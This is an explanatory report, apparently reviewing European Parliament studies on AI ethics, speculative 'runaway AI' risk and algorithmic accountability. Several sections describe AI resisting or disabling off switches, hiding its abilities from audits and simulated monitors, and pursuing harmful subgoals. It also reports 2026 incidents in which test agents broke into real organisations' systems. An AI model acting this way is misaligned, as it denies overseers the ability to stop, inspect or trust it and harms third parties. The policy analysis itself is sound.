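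The argument supports reflection even without an estimate of the probability. Reflection takes few resources, and it might show whether the chance is nearer to one in a thousand or one in a billion, so it would make little sense to require the estimate first. Without an estimate, however, the argument does not support preparation, at least where preparation is expensive.

Someone could invent a thousand disasters, each with a tiny chance of killing everybody, and no parliament could reflect on them all. Even reflecting on runaway AI therefore requires some reason to think it likelier than an arbitrary story. Boucher's account of the routes to general AI begins to give one, but he thought that all of them faced large obstacles. His case for paying attention is therefore weaker than if he had thought general AI was close, though it still has some force.

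The same reasoning applies to good outcomes. Boucher said so in 2019, giving a society without work as the hopeful counterpart to a loss of human autonomy. A small chance of an enormous benefit is a reason to oppose measures that would delay it, such as a general slowdown of research, but not measures that make a disaster less likely without causing any delay. The type of measure therefore matters as well as the size of the risk.

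### Hype and over-reliance

Boucher argues that speculative risks deserve some attention, but he warns against giving them too much. He writes that dramatic visions of the future generate hype and can have a disproportionate influence on public opinion. He lists them among the possible causes of an "AI winter", a period in which interest and investment dry up, as happened in the 1970s and the 1990s. In his view, people can turn away from the technology because utopian stories disappoint them or dystopian ones frighten them.

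Boucher returns to the point in his advice on public consultation. He says the results will be of limited value if organisers give citizens unbalanced information, for example by "overemphasising speculative risks" or by covering only the use of AI in public services, which would presumably make AI look better than it is. He wants citizens to hear about the full range of expected outcomes and uncertainties, so he is not asking organisers to leave speculative risks out.

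The evidence he cites on hype points to too much optimism about AI. Drawing on work published by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, he says that industry hype about speculative opportunities strongly influences media coverage of AI. He offers no comparable evidence that journalists or campaigners overstate speculative dangers, though they may well do so.

Boucher suggests that the greatest current challenge may be "over-reliance upon machines that are not as intelligent as we think", which he contrasts with the speculative problem of resisting domination by intelligent machines. He cites experiments in which people changed their own correct decisions to match a system's bad advice, and AI tools that claim to read emotions or predict job performance from a face. In his view, such tools have no sound scientific basis, however well engineers build them.

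These warnings are compatible with the argument from small chances, since someone can hold that runaway AI deserves a little attention and that over-reliance deserves much more. But the study gives no way to tell how much attention to speculative risk would be too much. That depends on how likely and how grave the risks are, and the study gives no probabilities, so its warning about overemphasis is as vague as its call for reflection.

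### The measures tied to speculative AI

Chapter 4 of the study has three sections, on policy, technology and society, each with seven themes. Boucher says it contains over 100 measures, and the individual entries total 114. He wants to show members how many options they have and does not recommend the measures as a package. In four entries, he suggests the measure might address superintelligence, runaway or self-improving AI, or artificial consciousness.

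*Controlling the pace of development.* Boucher thinks there could be a case for deliberately slowing some AI development, although legislators usually regard slower innovation as an unwanted side effect of regulation. Research could advance in small steps, with time after each one for the public and experts to judge whether it is unacceptable or creates a new danger. He credits Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) with the argument that people might find a "slow take-off", meaning a gradual rise from roughly human ability to something far greater, easier to manage than a rapid, exponential one. People can notice and correct mistakes if the rise takes ten years, but probably not if it takes a weekend.

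This is the most far-reaching of the four, and Boucher gives the part about superintelligence a single sentence. He does not say who would decide which advances are incremental or how anyone would measure them. If AGI requires one or more paradigm shifts, as he believes, a rule that allows only incremental research would forbid the work leading to AGI altogether. If he is wrong and AGI can come from many small improvements to existing methods, the rule might let it through, depending largely on how carefully the evaluators looked at each step.

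*Collaborating internationally.* Boucher suggests joint research and policy dialogue on sensitive subjects, such as self-improving AI and artificial consciousness, so that the key actors have relationships in place before anyone needs a coordinated response. He notes that researchers within the EU already collaborate a good deal and proposes bringing in governments and companies from elsewhere. Of the four options, this one is the easiest to justify without knowing the probabilities, because talking requires few resources and the contacts would be useful in other emergencies. But joint research differs from dialogue, because scientists who work together on self-improving AI may build it sooner as well as learn how to control it.

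A moratorium is a temporary or permanent ban on using or developing something. Boucher discusses bans on AI that people already use (facial recognition), AI that is feasible but not in use (fully autonomous lethal weapons), and AI that is speculative (artificial consciousness). He says all of these bans need broad consensus and trust, because otherwise developers may go underground or move to a country that will not enforce them. Thomas Metzinger had raised the same worry about relocation at the 2017 workshop.

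A ban on artificial consciousness would do little to prevent runaway AI, however, since an AI does not have to be conscious to escape control. The ban's purpose is to protect the AI, though a reader who sees "artificial consciousness" next to "self-improving AI" could easily confuse this concern with the danger that self-improving AI could pose to people. In the 2019 briefing, Boucher wrote that a conscious machine might be capable of potentially infinite suffering, and he listed its creation among the "red lines" that some people think nobody should cross. In 2020 he wrote that conscious AI might be entitled to rights.

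*Isolation.* Boucher mentions the suggestion that developers could wall off a potentially runaway AI by limiting its contact with the outside world.

He lists isolation with three other "speculative tech fixes" that would also require new technology but would mostly help with present problems. One is AI that accurately explains its own decisions. Another is AI that offers people several options to contest and choose from, instead of a final decision. The third is AI that marks everything it produces as machine-made. All three use speculative AI as a remedy, so counting every entry that mentions future technology would wrongly include them among the measures against runaway AI.

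Four of Boucher's 114 measures, or 3.5%, concern runaway AI. That share depends on how he divided his list, so it is weak evidence of how important he considered the subject. It is more significant that none of the 114 proposes research on the problem behind the paperclip scenario, in which nobody knew how to give a powerful machine an aim that it would pursue as they intended. Boucher proposes slowing such a machine down, discussing it with other countries or containing it, but he has no measure for building it so that it does what people want. His entry on advanced research covers salaries, visas and links between universities and firms.

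### General measures that might also help

Some of the other 110 measures might reduce the danger from runaway AI, although Boucher intended them for other purposes. He groups a few of them under "resilience", which he says could help with the challenges of present technology as well as speculative ones.

The precautionary principle fits the argument from small chances best, because authorities could act on it without first agreeing on a probability. It allows them to restrict a development that presents serious risks, even if nobody has clearly established those risks, and it puts the burden of proof on those who say the development is safe. Boucher's example is self-driving vehicles in crowded areas, which a regulator might treat as dangerous until their makers prove otherwise. The principle is harder to apply to AGI, because nobody could test a machine that does not exist, and demanding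 proof in advance could amount to a ban.

Kill switches let a person halt an automated process at once. Manufacturers already fit them to robots that could injure someone. Boucher writes that a kill switch for software would have to be easy for legitimate users to reach and secure against malicious ones, and that the system should keep a safe record of what it was doing before it stopped. He adds that people use such a switch only once a serious problem is visible, when it may be too late, so he calls it a last resort to be used alongside continual monitoring and prevention.

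That weakness would make the button useless in both of Boucher's scenarios. If an AI hid its abilities until it was ready to act, nobody would see a reason to press the button, and the paperclip machine would have a motive to disable it. Boucher comes close to the second point in a footnote about Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, where he mentions the view that it is unsafe for an AI to value its own future existence at all. He calls such ideas "somewhat moot" because today's AI cannot reflect in this way. But a machine could resist being switched off without valuing its existence for its own sake, as long as it had a goal that it could not achieve once it was off.

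Red teams, which attack a system to find its weak points, might do more against concealment because they look for trouble before it becomes obvious, and mandatory audits might too. Boucher points to the car emissions scandal, in which testing the finished product was not always enough and inspectors needed to see inside the system. He wanted audits to check compliance with the law and with user agreements, but a machine that behaves well only while someone is watching would pose much the same problem as those cars. This comparison, from a passage on transparency for consumers, is perhaps the study's most useful for thinking about an AI that hides what it can do.

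### "Alignment" as fit with social values

The 2019 briefing uses "align" once in the sense familiar from AI safety research, when Boucher writes that an AI might develop goals that do not align with those of its human creators. He dropped the word when he rewrote the passage in 2020.

Elsewhere in the study, in a half-page section called "Value alignment", Boucher uses the term differently, to mean how well AI fits widely held social values such as privacy and non-discrimination. His example of a poor fit is facial recognition, which has led to opposition and controversy. He says that engineers can write values into a rule-based system as explicit instructions, and that in machine learning they can influence values by controlling the training data. Authorities can also limit a system to certain contexts. In his conclusions, he calls for safeguards that align AI with "European values and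 EU law".

A system can be aligned in one sense and not in the other. A facial recognition system that picks people out of a crowd as the police intended is aligned with its users, yet it may offend most of the people in the crowd. Parliament can ban or restrict such a system. The paperclip machine does not do what the person instructing it meant, and a law cannot correct that, although legislators could pay for research into how to build a machine that does. A member who looked up "alignment" in the study would find the first problem discussed at some length and might reasonably assume that it was the only one.

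Boucher also argues that values change and that technology can lock them in. He says it would be inexcusable to build AI with the values of the 1920s, and that the citizens of 2120 may feel the same about ours. He therefore wants "flexibility-by-design", so that later generations can revise what engineers build now. Flexibility matters for a face scanner, which a city can remove, but it would matter far more for a superintelligence that had a reason to stop anyone from changing its aims. Boucher does not make this connection.

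### Two "What if" notes

Boucher also wrote two short notes on related subjects. *What if artificial intelligence made work obsolete?* (Boucher, 2020) asks what would happen if AI worked as well as people, or perhaps better, without taking holidays. A machine that could do this in most professions would meet Müller and Bostrom's definition of high-level machine intelligence, so the question is close to one about general AI, but its focus is jobs. Boucher cites the note in the study, where he gives a bleak answer and a hopeful one. In the first, displaced workers become an "irrelevant underclass" with no bargaining power. In the second, a "Digital Athens", robots do the work that slaves did in the ancient city. He adds that both could come true at once, in different countries.

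*What if we chose new metaphors for artificial intelligence?* (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2021) argues that metaphors such as "intelligence" and "race" emphasise competition over cooperation. Boucher had explained the problem with "race" a year earlier in the study. The word implies one finish line and one winner, and those who think they are behind feel compelled to copy the leader, which leads to a race to the bottom. This affects the measures on speculative AI, because a parliament that believes it is in a race will find it hard to vote for controlling the pace. Boucher still uses the word himself in the last of the study's five conclusions, which is that Europe needs to run "its own AI race".

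### "No such risks" after the incidents of 2026

When Boucher wrote that today's AI presents no such risks, he meant that the AI of 2020 posed no existential threat to humanity. That was surely true. Most of the civilian systems he had described could do little in the world without a person's help. He also described weapons such as the Harpy drone, which finds and destroys radar systems without human supervision, but a machine built for that one task did not threaten humanity as a whole.

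In 2026 AI companies disclosed several incidents in which they had partly lost control of their own agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. During tests, some of these agents broke into the computer systems of real organisations without anyone's authorisation. None of the incidents came close to threatening humanity, so they do not show that today's AI poses the risk Boucher had in mind. They fit the part of his definition of runaway AI about escaping human control much more than the part about an AI taking charge of its own development. They also resemble the paperclip scenario more than the one about secret aims, in that the agents pursued a task people had set them in ways that nobody wanted. The likeness is limited, because the victims of a break-in can repair their systems, whereas the paperclip scenario ends in human extinction.

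The study's third chapter lists bias, privacy and competition as current challenges, and losing control of an AI as a speculative one. That division is now out of date, because a system has since acted outside the limits that people set for it, which makes a small loss of control a current challenge. This also strengthens the case for reflection, since one step in a story that might have seemed arbitrary in 2020 has now happened. It does not show how likely the remaining steps are.

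The general measures suit such incidents better than most of the four that Boucher tied to speculative AI. A ban on artificial consciousness would have made no difference, but red teams, audits, secure records and a working off switch might have. Legislators can require all of these safeguards for agents that already exist.

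## The 2020 survey of AI ethics concerns and initiatives

In March 2020, three months before Boucher's longer explainer, STOA published *The ethics of artificial intelligence*, a survey it had commissioned from Bird and colleagues at the University of the West of England. The survey describes the moral concerns people had raised about AI and reviews the guidelines that organisations and governments had written in response.

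Perhaps three of the main text's 91 pages deal with AI that exceeds human abilities or escapes human control. Bird and colleagues do not list either issue among the gaps they found in existing guidelines. But those few pages do cover research on how to build a machine that will let people switch it off, which none of Boucher's 114 measures addresses.

### How the survey was made

Bird and colleagues drew up two lists of concerns. For chapter 2, they read academic literature on the use of AI and sorted the issues by what AI affects: society, human psychology, finance, the law, the environment and trust. For chapter 3, they collected "initiatives", a loose term for organisations, projects and declarations concerned with AI ethics, and sorted the harms these address into 12 categories, from human rights to existential risk. They also reviewed technical standards and national AI strategies, mostly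 as these stood in May 2019. They interviewed John Havens of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers whose guidelines they cite most, and Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and technology at University College London.

The survey's table of initiatives has 22 entries, including a German institute that Facebook funded with $7.5 million, an international trade union federation and several robotics networks. The survey gives no criteria for choosing them. It also reports that at least 22 sets of ethical principles had appeared since January 2017, but the match seems to be a coincidence, because the table lists publications for only eight of the entries.

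To find gaps, the survey assessed how well two international frameworks dealt with each issue from chapter 2. The EU's consisted of a Commission policy paper of April 2018 and the ethics guidelines that the Commission's expert group completed a year later. The other was a set of principles issued in May 2019 by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. On the environment, for example, the survey noted that the OECD wants AI to be good for the planet but doesn't explain how, whereas the expert group suggests examining energy use along the whole supply chain. The survey reported a gap where the treatment seemed thin, but it had no scale for judging this.

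Existential risk is a category in chapter 3 but has no heading in chapter 2, so under this procedure Bird and colleagues never checked it against the two frameworks. They probably didn't intend this omission. Superintelligence does come up in chapter 2, in a section on control, but the comparison in chapter 6 goes through chapter 2 by section number and doesn't cite that section. They say only that the expert group discusses human oversight and a "stop button" and that the OECD mentions neither.

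The narrow comparison fits the University of the West of England's description of the project. Its project page, *EU Parliament*, written while the work was under way, describes a report "focusing on immediate issues faced by society" that would compare initiatives with contemporary issues. The page lists two planned case studies, on healthcare and autonomous vehicles. The finished study has a third, on warfare, so the scope evidently widened later.

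Bird and colleagues define AI ethics more broadly in the study than the project page does. Their definition ranges from immediate concerns such as privacy, through the effect on jobs, to "longer-term concerns" about AI that reaches or exceeds human abilities. They call all such AI superintelligence, even if it only matches people. They also say that all existing AI is narrow, and that even a robot able to cook for an elderly person, wash up and help her dress remains a distant goal.

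### Fear of losing control, and research on the off switch

The survey gives its own fullest account of long-term risk at the end of chapter 2, in a part on public trust. It describes people's fear that AI might surpass human abilities, take control of resources and outcompete humans to extinction. It adds that an AI with carefully chosen goals could still develop harmful subgoals. In an example borrowed from the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, a robot taught to improve its chess learns to shoot the people who switch it off at night, because switching it off deprives it of resources it needs.

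The chess robot is a more useful example than Boucher's paperclip machine because it shows how an innocent goal can give a machine a reason to resist being switched off. But Bird and colleagues then say that "most researchers agree this threat is unlikely to occur", without citing anyone. The claim may well be true, but a member of Parliament can't learn from it how small the risk is, since "unlikely" could mean one chance in ten or one in a billion.

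Bird and colleagues place the subject under trust, which changes what counts as a solution. They want people to keep ultimate oversight of AI "to maintain trust". But trusting AI would not make the public safer from a real danger, and if the danger is imaginary, better information might restore trust more easily than new controls would.

Bird and colleagues summarise two proposals for preventing AI systems from resisting shutdown. A shutdown ends a reinforcement learning system's chance to collect more rewards, so the system may learn to disable the switch or stop people from reaching it. In a 2016 paper, Orseau and Armstrong adjusted certain kinds of reinforcement learning so that the system does not learn to avoid interruptions. Riedl and Harrison suggested a button that would divert the AI into a simulated world, where it could go on collecting rewards without hurting anyone.

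Another proposal, by Hadfield-Menell and others, comes closest to the problem of alignment, though the study gives it only one sentence. They propose leaving the machine unsure of what people want. In an invented example, a robot is considering an action that has a 70% chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 30% chance of losing her 10.

| What the robot does | Calculation | Expected points for the owner |
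|---|---|---|
| Switches itself off | Nothing happens | 0 |
| Disables the switch and acts | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 | 4 |
| Leaves the switch to an owner who never errs | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 | 7 |
| Leaves the switch to an owner who errs 20% of the time | 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 10 | 5 |

A robot that cares only about its owner's points therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone, since the robot learns something new from her decision to use it. This reason weakens as she makes more mistakes, and above an error rate of 30%, the robot would serve her better by ignoring her. The reason also disappears if the robot becomes certain of what she wants, which is dangerous if the robot is wrong.

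Bird and colleagues end their discussion of the "big red button" with criticisms from Arnold and Scheutz, who argue that by the time anyone presses it, the system has already gone rogue and it is too late. The two critics also argue that such proposals concern machines far more advanced than today's and distract from holding existing systems to account. They propose building an "ethical core" into each system, hidden from the system itself. The core would continually test the system's decisions in a simulated world and monitor it for deviant behaviour.

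Unlike an ordinary off switch, this deals with concealment, but it works only if the machine does not know it is in a simulation. A machine clever enough to hide its intentions might also notice how the simulation differs from the world, and behave well only in the simulation.

For a member of Parliament, these two pages were probably the best introduction to the technical side of the problem that STOA published that year. But they lead to no policy option, and Bird and colleagues do not suggest in their conclusions that the EU pay for such research or require developers to do it.

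### Existential risk in the words of others

In chapter 3, Bird and colleagues mostly report the initiatives' views. Only one of the 22 entries in their table, the Future of Life Institute, lists general or superintelligent AI among its concerns. The institute is an American non-profit that works on risks to humanity's survival.

The section on existential risk takes up about half a page. It opens with the institute's view that the danger lies in competence, not malevolence, and quotes its comparison with ants. Someone who builds a hydroelectric dam has nothing against ants, but will flood any anthill in the valley. Bird and colleagues introduce this comparison by saying that AI will go on learning and may develop aims at odds with ours. But the engineer's aims never change in the ant example. The engineer wanted green energy from the start and gave no weight to the ants. The summary therefore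 combines two scenarios that Boucher kept separate, and a reader could conclude that a machine with fixed aims would be safe.

The longest paragraph in the section is about autonomous weapons. The IEEE wants people to keep meaningful control of them and to hold identifiable operators responsible. These weapons can kill on a large scale, but the people who deploy them intend harm. Even the question Bird and colleagues use to define the category is about an arms race and keeping advanced machine learning "manageable", and doesn't mention extinction.

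They also draw on the institute's Asilomar principles, 23 rules named after the Californian conference centre where researchers discussed them in 2017. The last five come under the heading "longer-term issues".

| Asilomar principle on longer-term issues | Treatment by Bird and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI | Reported under existential risk |
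| Advanced AI could be a profound change in the history of life, and needs matching care | Change reported as a fact; call for care left out |
| Plan for catastrophic or existential risks in proportion to their expected impact | Reported as planning for possible longer-term risks |
| Put strict controls on AI that improves or copies itself | Left out |
| Develop superintelligence only for widely shared ideals and the benefit of all humanity | Reported under trust, as a rule about AI in general |

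The most telling row is the last, where the original sentence is about superintelligence. Bird and colleagues put "AI" at the start, quote the rest, and offer the principle as a way to build public trust. This was presumably an innocent simplification, and the principle makes sense either way. But someone who searched the study for "superintelligence" would not find the one principle that says what superintelligence should be for.

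The phrase "in proportion to their expected impact" in the third row is a rule for deciding how much effort a risk deserves. Boucher's argument from very small chances had no such rule.

Most of the other initiatives that mention control or safety address present systems. The IEEE wants people to keep complete control over AI. It also encourages a "safety mindset", in which researchers look for unintended behaviour in advance and review boards evaluate their projects. It was also drafting a standard for systems that fail safely. These measures could help with more powerful AI, but in Bird and colleagues' description, the IEEE does not propose them for that purpose.

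The survey's vocabulary is consistent with this. The word "catastrophic" does not appear in the main text. "Aligned" nearly always refers to public morals or social norms, as in Boucher's section on value alignment. The passage on control is the only place where Bird and colleagues use it for a machine whose goals match what people need.

### Crime, weapons and a robot that lies in order to become good

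Bird and colleagues write much more about misuse than about superintelligence, though mostly about crimes with a limited number of victims. A gang might smuggle drugs in an unmanned submarine. A fraudster could clone a customer's voice from a 20-minute recording and phone her bank. Share-trading software might learn by itself to mislead other traders by placing orders that are not meant to be carried out. They do not discuss biological weapons or attacks on power grids.

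The survey comes closest to discussing catastrophic misuse in its case study on warfare. It cites Allen and Chan's conclusion that AI could transform war at least as much as nuclear weapons did. It predicts untraceable robot snipers and car bombs that need no suicidal driver. It also warns that cheap drones could make expensive aircraft obsolete, and says a military could buy a million $1,000 quadcopters for the price of one aircraft costing over $100 million. That figure is wrong, since $100 million would buy only 100,000 quadcopters and a million would cost $1 billion. Even the smaller number is alarming, because a small state or a well-funded armed group might be able to afford it.

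The risk is that delivering explosives, which once required a powerful state and millions of dollars, might come to cost only hundreds of dollars. This is the study's most fully explained route to large-scale harm, and it requires AI no more capable than a delivery drone's. Bird and colleagues make no recommendation about weapons in their conclusions.

A search for only the usual terms would miss a passage in an appendix on teaching ethics to robots. It describes a machine instructed to choose whatever behaviour leads to the most happiness. The machine works out that it could produce more happiness later if it first became better at learning. So it puts learning ahead of happiness for a while, and may rob, lie and kill along the way, in order to become "an ethical paragon later".

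This story describes self-improvement and a dangerous subgoal without using the words "superintelligence" or "control". It shows how a machine with a kind aim might do terrible things. The word "temporarily" is little comfort, since the machine might always have more to learn. Bird and colleagues present the story only as a drawback of letting robots learn morality for themselves. At the end of the appendix, they report Bogosian's suggestion that designers should make machines fundamentally uncertain about morality. This resembles the proposal, some 55 pages earlier, to keep a machine uncertain about what its owner wants, but they do not connect the two.

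### The gaps that reached members

Few members will have read all 91 pages, but more will have seen the abstract or the four-page options brief, *The ethics of artificial intelligence* (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2020), which focuses on the expert group's guidelines. The abstract and the brief list slightly different gaps.

| Gap | In the abstract | In the brief | What was missing |
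|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing the benefits of AI | Yes | Yes | The question of who gets the profits, data and solutions |
| Exploited workers | Yes | Yes | Hidden or harmful jobs, such as labelling images or screening violent videos |
| Energy | Yes | Yes | Whether "harm" includes using up resources and burning polluting fuel |
| Responsibility | Yes | No | Who answers for a system that has changed through learning |
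| Human relationships | Yes | No | Detail on attachment to robots and its effects on people |
| Financial crime | No | Yes | Any treatment of crimes committed with the help of AI |

Neither list includes risks from general AI or from loss of control. The lists do cover some long-term harm, since they include energy use, which affects the climate far into the future. The abstract also mentions "more complex and less certain implications of AI", which might have included superintelligence, but its example is human relationships.

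Bird and colleagues list responsibility as a gap, which is odd because they say in chapter 6 that both frameworks deal adequately with accountability and that the expert group handles liability suitably. Elsewhere they point out that it is hard to blame a programmer for a system that has learned to behave differently since she wrote it. They may have had that problem in mind, but the inclusion of responsibility suggests that the choice of gaps depended a good deal on judgement.

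The brief cites the Future of Life Institute twice, for the ideas of declaring AI a good for everyone's benefit instead of a private one and of taxing AI to support displaced workers. Because both ideas are economic, a member who knew the institute only from the brief would have thought it was concerned with inequality.

Two of the brief's general suggestions could still apply to more dangerous systems. One is to make developers prove that their products are safe, which resembles Boucher's use of the precautionary principle. The other is to develop new ways of assessing technologies while people can still shape them. How much either would help with runaway AI depends on when developers must provide the proof. Proof provided just before sale would come too late if a system escaped control during training or testing.

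### What the expert group said about the longer term

Bird and colleagues did not look for superintelligence in the expert group's guidelines, but the draft published for comment in December 2018 included a short passage on longer-term concerns. Its examples were artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, and AGI that keeps improving itself without supervision. The Commission had appointed 52 experts to the group, including Thomas Metzinger, one of the 2018 collection's four authors. Like Boucher, the group justified the passage with an argument from very small chances. It also admitted that its members disagreed about the chapter on critical concerns, which contained the passage, and asked the public for its views.

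The final text of April 2019 still has a passage on longer-term concerns, in which the group asks for regular assessments because the possible impact is high and the course of development is uncertain. But the group moved the examples into a footnote, where it added superintelligence to them and noted that many people think them unrealistic.

The passage is also separate from the group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI, which include human oversight, technical robustness and accountability. The group's checklist for developers follows these requirements, so a company could complete it without considering whether its system might improve itself, although it would have to consider whether someone could stop the system safely.

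Bird and colleagues counted energy as a gap even though the expert group had mentioned it, given examples and put it on the checklist. By that standard, the group's few sentences and footnote on long-term risk would surely have counted as a gap too, yet the survey omits the subject. The OECD's five principles, as Bird and colleagues summarise them, contain nothing specific on long-term risk either.

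### From principles to written records

In June 2020 STOA published another study of AI ethics, *Artificial intelligence: From ethics to policy*, by Aimee van Wynsberghe, a philosopher of technology. She had been a member of the expert group and had helped found the Foundation for Responsible Robotics, one of the initiatives in the table. Bird and colleagues had shown that there were already plenty of principles, and she asked how a public body could put them into practice.

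Van Wynsberghe regards the introduction of AI into public services as an experiment on society that nobody should begin without preparation. She proposes that before a public body uses a system, it should record the procedures it followed and the ethical decisions it made. For example, a city that buys software to rank housing applications would write down who approved the data, what kinds of error it expected and why it thought them acceptable. If the software later pushed disabled applicants down the list, a court or a journalist could see whether officials had foreseen the problem.

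This is more concrete than most of the guidelines in the survey, and easier to enforce, since an inspector can check whether a record exists. It is better suited to harms from a particular office's use of a system than to dangers that arise in a company's laboratory, because a city's record begins only when the city considers using the product. Developers could keep similar records during training, which might show when they first noticed a worrying ability, but her study was about public administrations and their suppliers.

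### What a survey of guidelines can show

A survey like this one is good at showing where people agree. Bird and colleagues found that all the initiatives were concerned with human rights and transparency. They also noted that Singapore gave ethics a prominent place in its strategy, while Japan, South Korea and Taiwan left it out almost completely. Knowing where people agree is useful to legislators because a rule that many organisations already accept will probably meet less resistance.

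Agreement among the initiatives is weak evidence of how serious a danger is, however. Some of it is not independent, since the G20's principles are essentially a shortened version of the OECD's. Companies were also involved in several of the initiatives. According to the table, Google alone supported or helped to create three of the 22. A text that has to satisfy its sponsors and a large membership is likely to be strongest on uncontroversial points, and the expert group's footnote is an example of what can happen to a point that members dispute.

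The choice of initiatives matters at least as much. Only the Future of Life Institute, one of 22 entries (4.5%), lists superintelligence among its concerns, which makes it look like a fringe interest. By May 2019, Bird and colleagues could have included four more initiatives that dealt with the dangers of very advanced AI: the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and OpenAI's 2018 charter. Adding them would have raised the share to 5 in 26, or 19%, while dropping the Future of Life Institute from the original table would have reduced it to zero. Bird and colleagues give no rule for inclusion, so none of these figures is more correct than the others, and none measures the risk.

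Surveyors who take their list of concerns from the guidelines they review cannot find a concern that all the guidelines omit. Bird and colleagues partly avoided this problem by starting from academic literature, which led them to ask about people who label data for a living. They estimate, following Gray and Suri, that there are 20 million of these workers, whose working conditions the expert group had not mentioned. The same method would have worked for superintelligence, because they had read the literature on it and described the danger in chapter 2, but they did not carry the question over into chapter 6.

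## Algorithmic accountability, data protection and sector studies

A year before the ethics survey, STOA published two studies on who should answer for software that treats people unfairly. A legal briefing came out at about the same time, and a study of data protection law followed in June 2020. All four papers deal with algorithmic accountability, the arrangements that make someone answerable for what an automated decision system does. Such systems score job applicants, estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or decide which school a child attends.

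These papers are mostly about narrow AI that public bodies and companies already used. The data protection study also discusses the danger from general AI, but concludes that it is too early for policy to deal with it.

### Four papers on law and accountability

The European Parliament's *Understanding algorithmic decision-making* (2019) concentrates on the technology. In it, Claude Castelluccia and Daniel Le Métayer of Inria, the French national institute for computing research, review what was known about algorithmic decision systems and sort the harms by who suffers them. Individuals may face discrimination, firms may lose access to a market, and manipulation may threaten democracy. Wahl (2019), in *EP-Studies on Algorithmic Decision-Making*, highlights their criminal justice examples, which include predictive policing and sentencing.

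The two studies' main remedy is to make the provider or operator show that a system meets the requirements. STOA (2019) explained in a post on the studies that this cannot guarantee that nothing goes wrong, but that rigorous certification and regular audits can reveal problems. Supervisory authorities would need the right to examine a system's source code and, if necessary, its training data.

The companion study, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *A governance framework for algorithmic accountability and transparency* (2019), is about rules and institutions. Ansgar Koene of the University of Nottingham wrote it with eight co-authors, two of them from the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York. They reviewed academic papers, laws, technical standards and news reports, but did not test any systems themselves. The harm they study is unfairness, such as face recognition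 that works worst on darker-skinned women.

"A governance framework for algorithmic accountability and transparency" proposes four options: better public education and support for watchdogs and whistleblowers; accountability rules for public bodies; regulatory oversight and legal liability for companies; and international coordination.

The commission was narrow. STOA wanted options for making the algorithms behind online business models more accountable and for preventing bias, according to *European Parliament Science Technology Options Assessment*, a page from UnBias, a research project that Koene worked on. Koene and his co-authors searched for phrases such as "algorithmic governance" and "algorithmic literacy", which would turn up little of the literature on superintelligence.

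Mihalis Kritikos, the STOA official who also managed the governance study, wrote the March 2019 briefing *Artificial Intelligence ante portas* ("at the gates"). It reviews the legal and ethical questions that AI raises and the EU's early responses. Kritikos is mainly concerned that laws written for human decisions may leave nobody clearly responsible when a machine decides.

Giovanni Sartor, a legal scholar at the European University Institute in Florence, wrote *The impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on artificial intelligence* (2020) with Francesca Lagioia. They examined how far AI fits each principle of the GDPR, the EU's main law on personal data. The harms they consider include intrusive profiling and unfair automated decisions. AI is hardest to reconcile with purpose limitation, because machine learning is valuable partly for finding uses of data that nobody had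 planned. Under that rule, an organisation must collect data for a stated purpose and not reuse it for an incompatible one. Sartor thinks a sensible reading of the law leaves room for AI, but that its vague terms give developers too little guidance. He wants data protection authorities to provide more guidance and people to be able to enforce their rights collectively.

### How an accurate tool accuses innocent people

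A tool with a small error rate can make many errors if it checks enough people. Suppose police cameras at a railway station compare 500,000 faces a day with a list of wanted people, five of whom pass through. The tool is right about 99.99% of people, whether or not they are on the list.

| | On the list | Not on the list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 5 | 499,995 | 500,000 |
| Flagged | 5 | 50 | 55 |
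| Not flagged | 0 | 499,945 | 499,945 |

Fifty of the 55 people the tool flags, or 91%, are innocent. If only one wanted person came through, the figure would be 98%. A tool that never flagged anyone would be useless, but it would classify 99.999% of passengers correctly, which is more than the real tool does.

Whether the police should use the tool depends on what they do when it flags someone. If an officer spends five minutes checking each flagged person's papers, the checks take under five hours of work a day and cause some embarrassment. If officers arrest everyone the tool flags, they will wrongly arrest more than 18,000 people a year. Boucher describes applying AI to tasks it is badly suited to as overuse, and this tool could be suitable for deciding whose papers to check but quite unsuitable for deciding whom to arrest.

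The average can also hide differences in error rates between groups. If one group makes up a tenth of the passengers and the tool errs five times as often for them as for everyone else, they will receive about 18 of the 50 false alarms.

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news site ProPublica checked the program's scores for 7,000 people arrested in Florida. It found that black people were almost twice as likely as white people to get a high-risk label and then not reoffend. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that the program was about 60% accurate for both groups.

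Both claims can be true at once. In this invented example, half of group A and a fifth of group B reoffend, and the program identifies 60% of the reoffenders in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| Share of flags that are right | 60% | 60% |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 40% | 10% |

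A flag is equally reliable in both groups, yet a harmless member of group A is four times as likely to get one. Koene and colleagues cite a proof by Kleinberg and others that, outside special cases, no risk score can satisfy three common fairness conditions at once. Better engineering will not remove the conflict, so someone has to choose which condition matters most and defend the choice. In Loomis, the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided that a defendant had no right to know how COMPAS had calculated his score. The accountability studies are largely an attempt to help people in his position.

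### How the algorithmic impact assessment works

Publishing the software would not help Loomis much, because even the developers of a machine learning system may not be able to explain why it reached a particular result. Koene and colleagues therefore put more weight on how a system behaves. A tester can change one fact in a loan application, such as the applicant's sex, and see whether the answer changes. This method is limited because a system may react to combinations of facts, and thirty yes-or-no facts allow more than a billion combinations.

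The study's most detailed proposal is the algorithmic impact assessment, which AI Now had developed. It resembles the assessment that a government makes of a new road's effect on the environment. A public authority has to complete it before committing itself to a system, whether it buys the system or builds its own. Koene and colleagues describe seven steps:

1. The authority publishes its definition of an algorithmic system. The definition should cover software that allocates school places but not a spell-checker.
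2. It announces the purpose, scope and intended use of the system it is considering, with a timetable. If it decides that the system needs no assessment, it publishes that decision in an archive before using the system, so that people can object.
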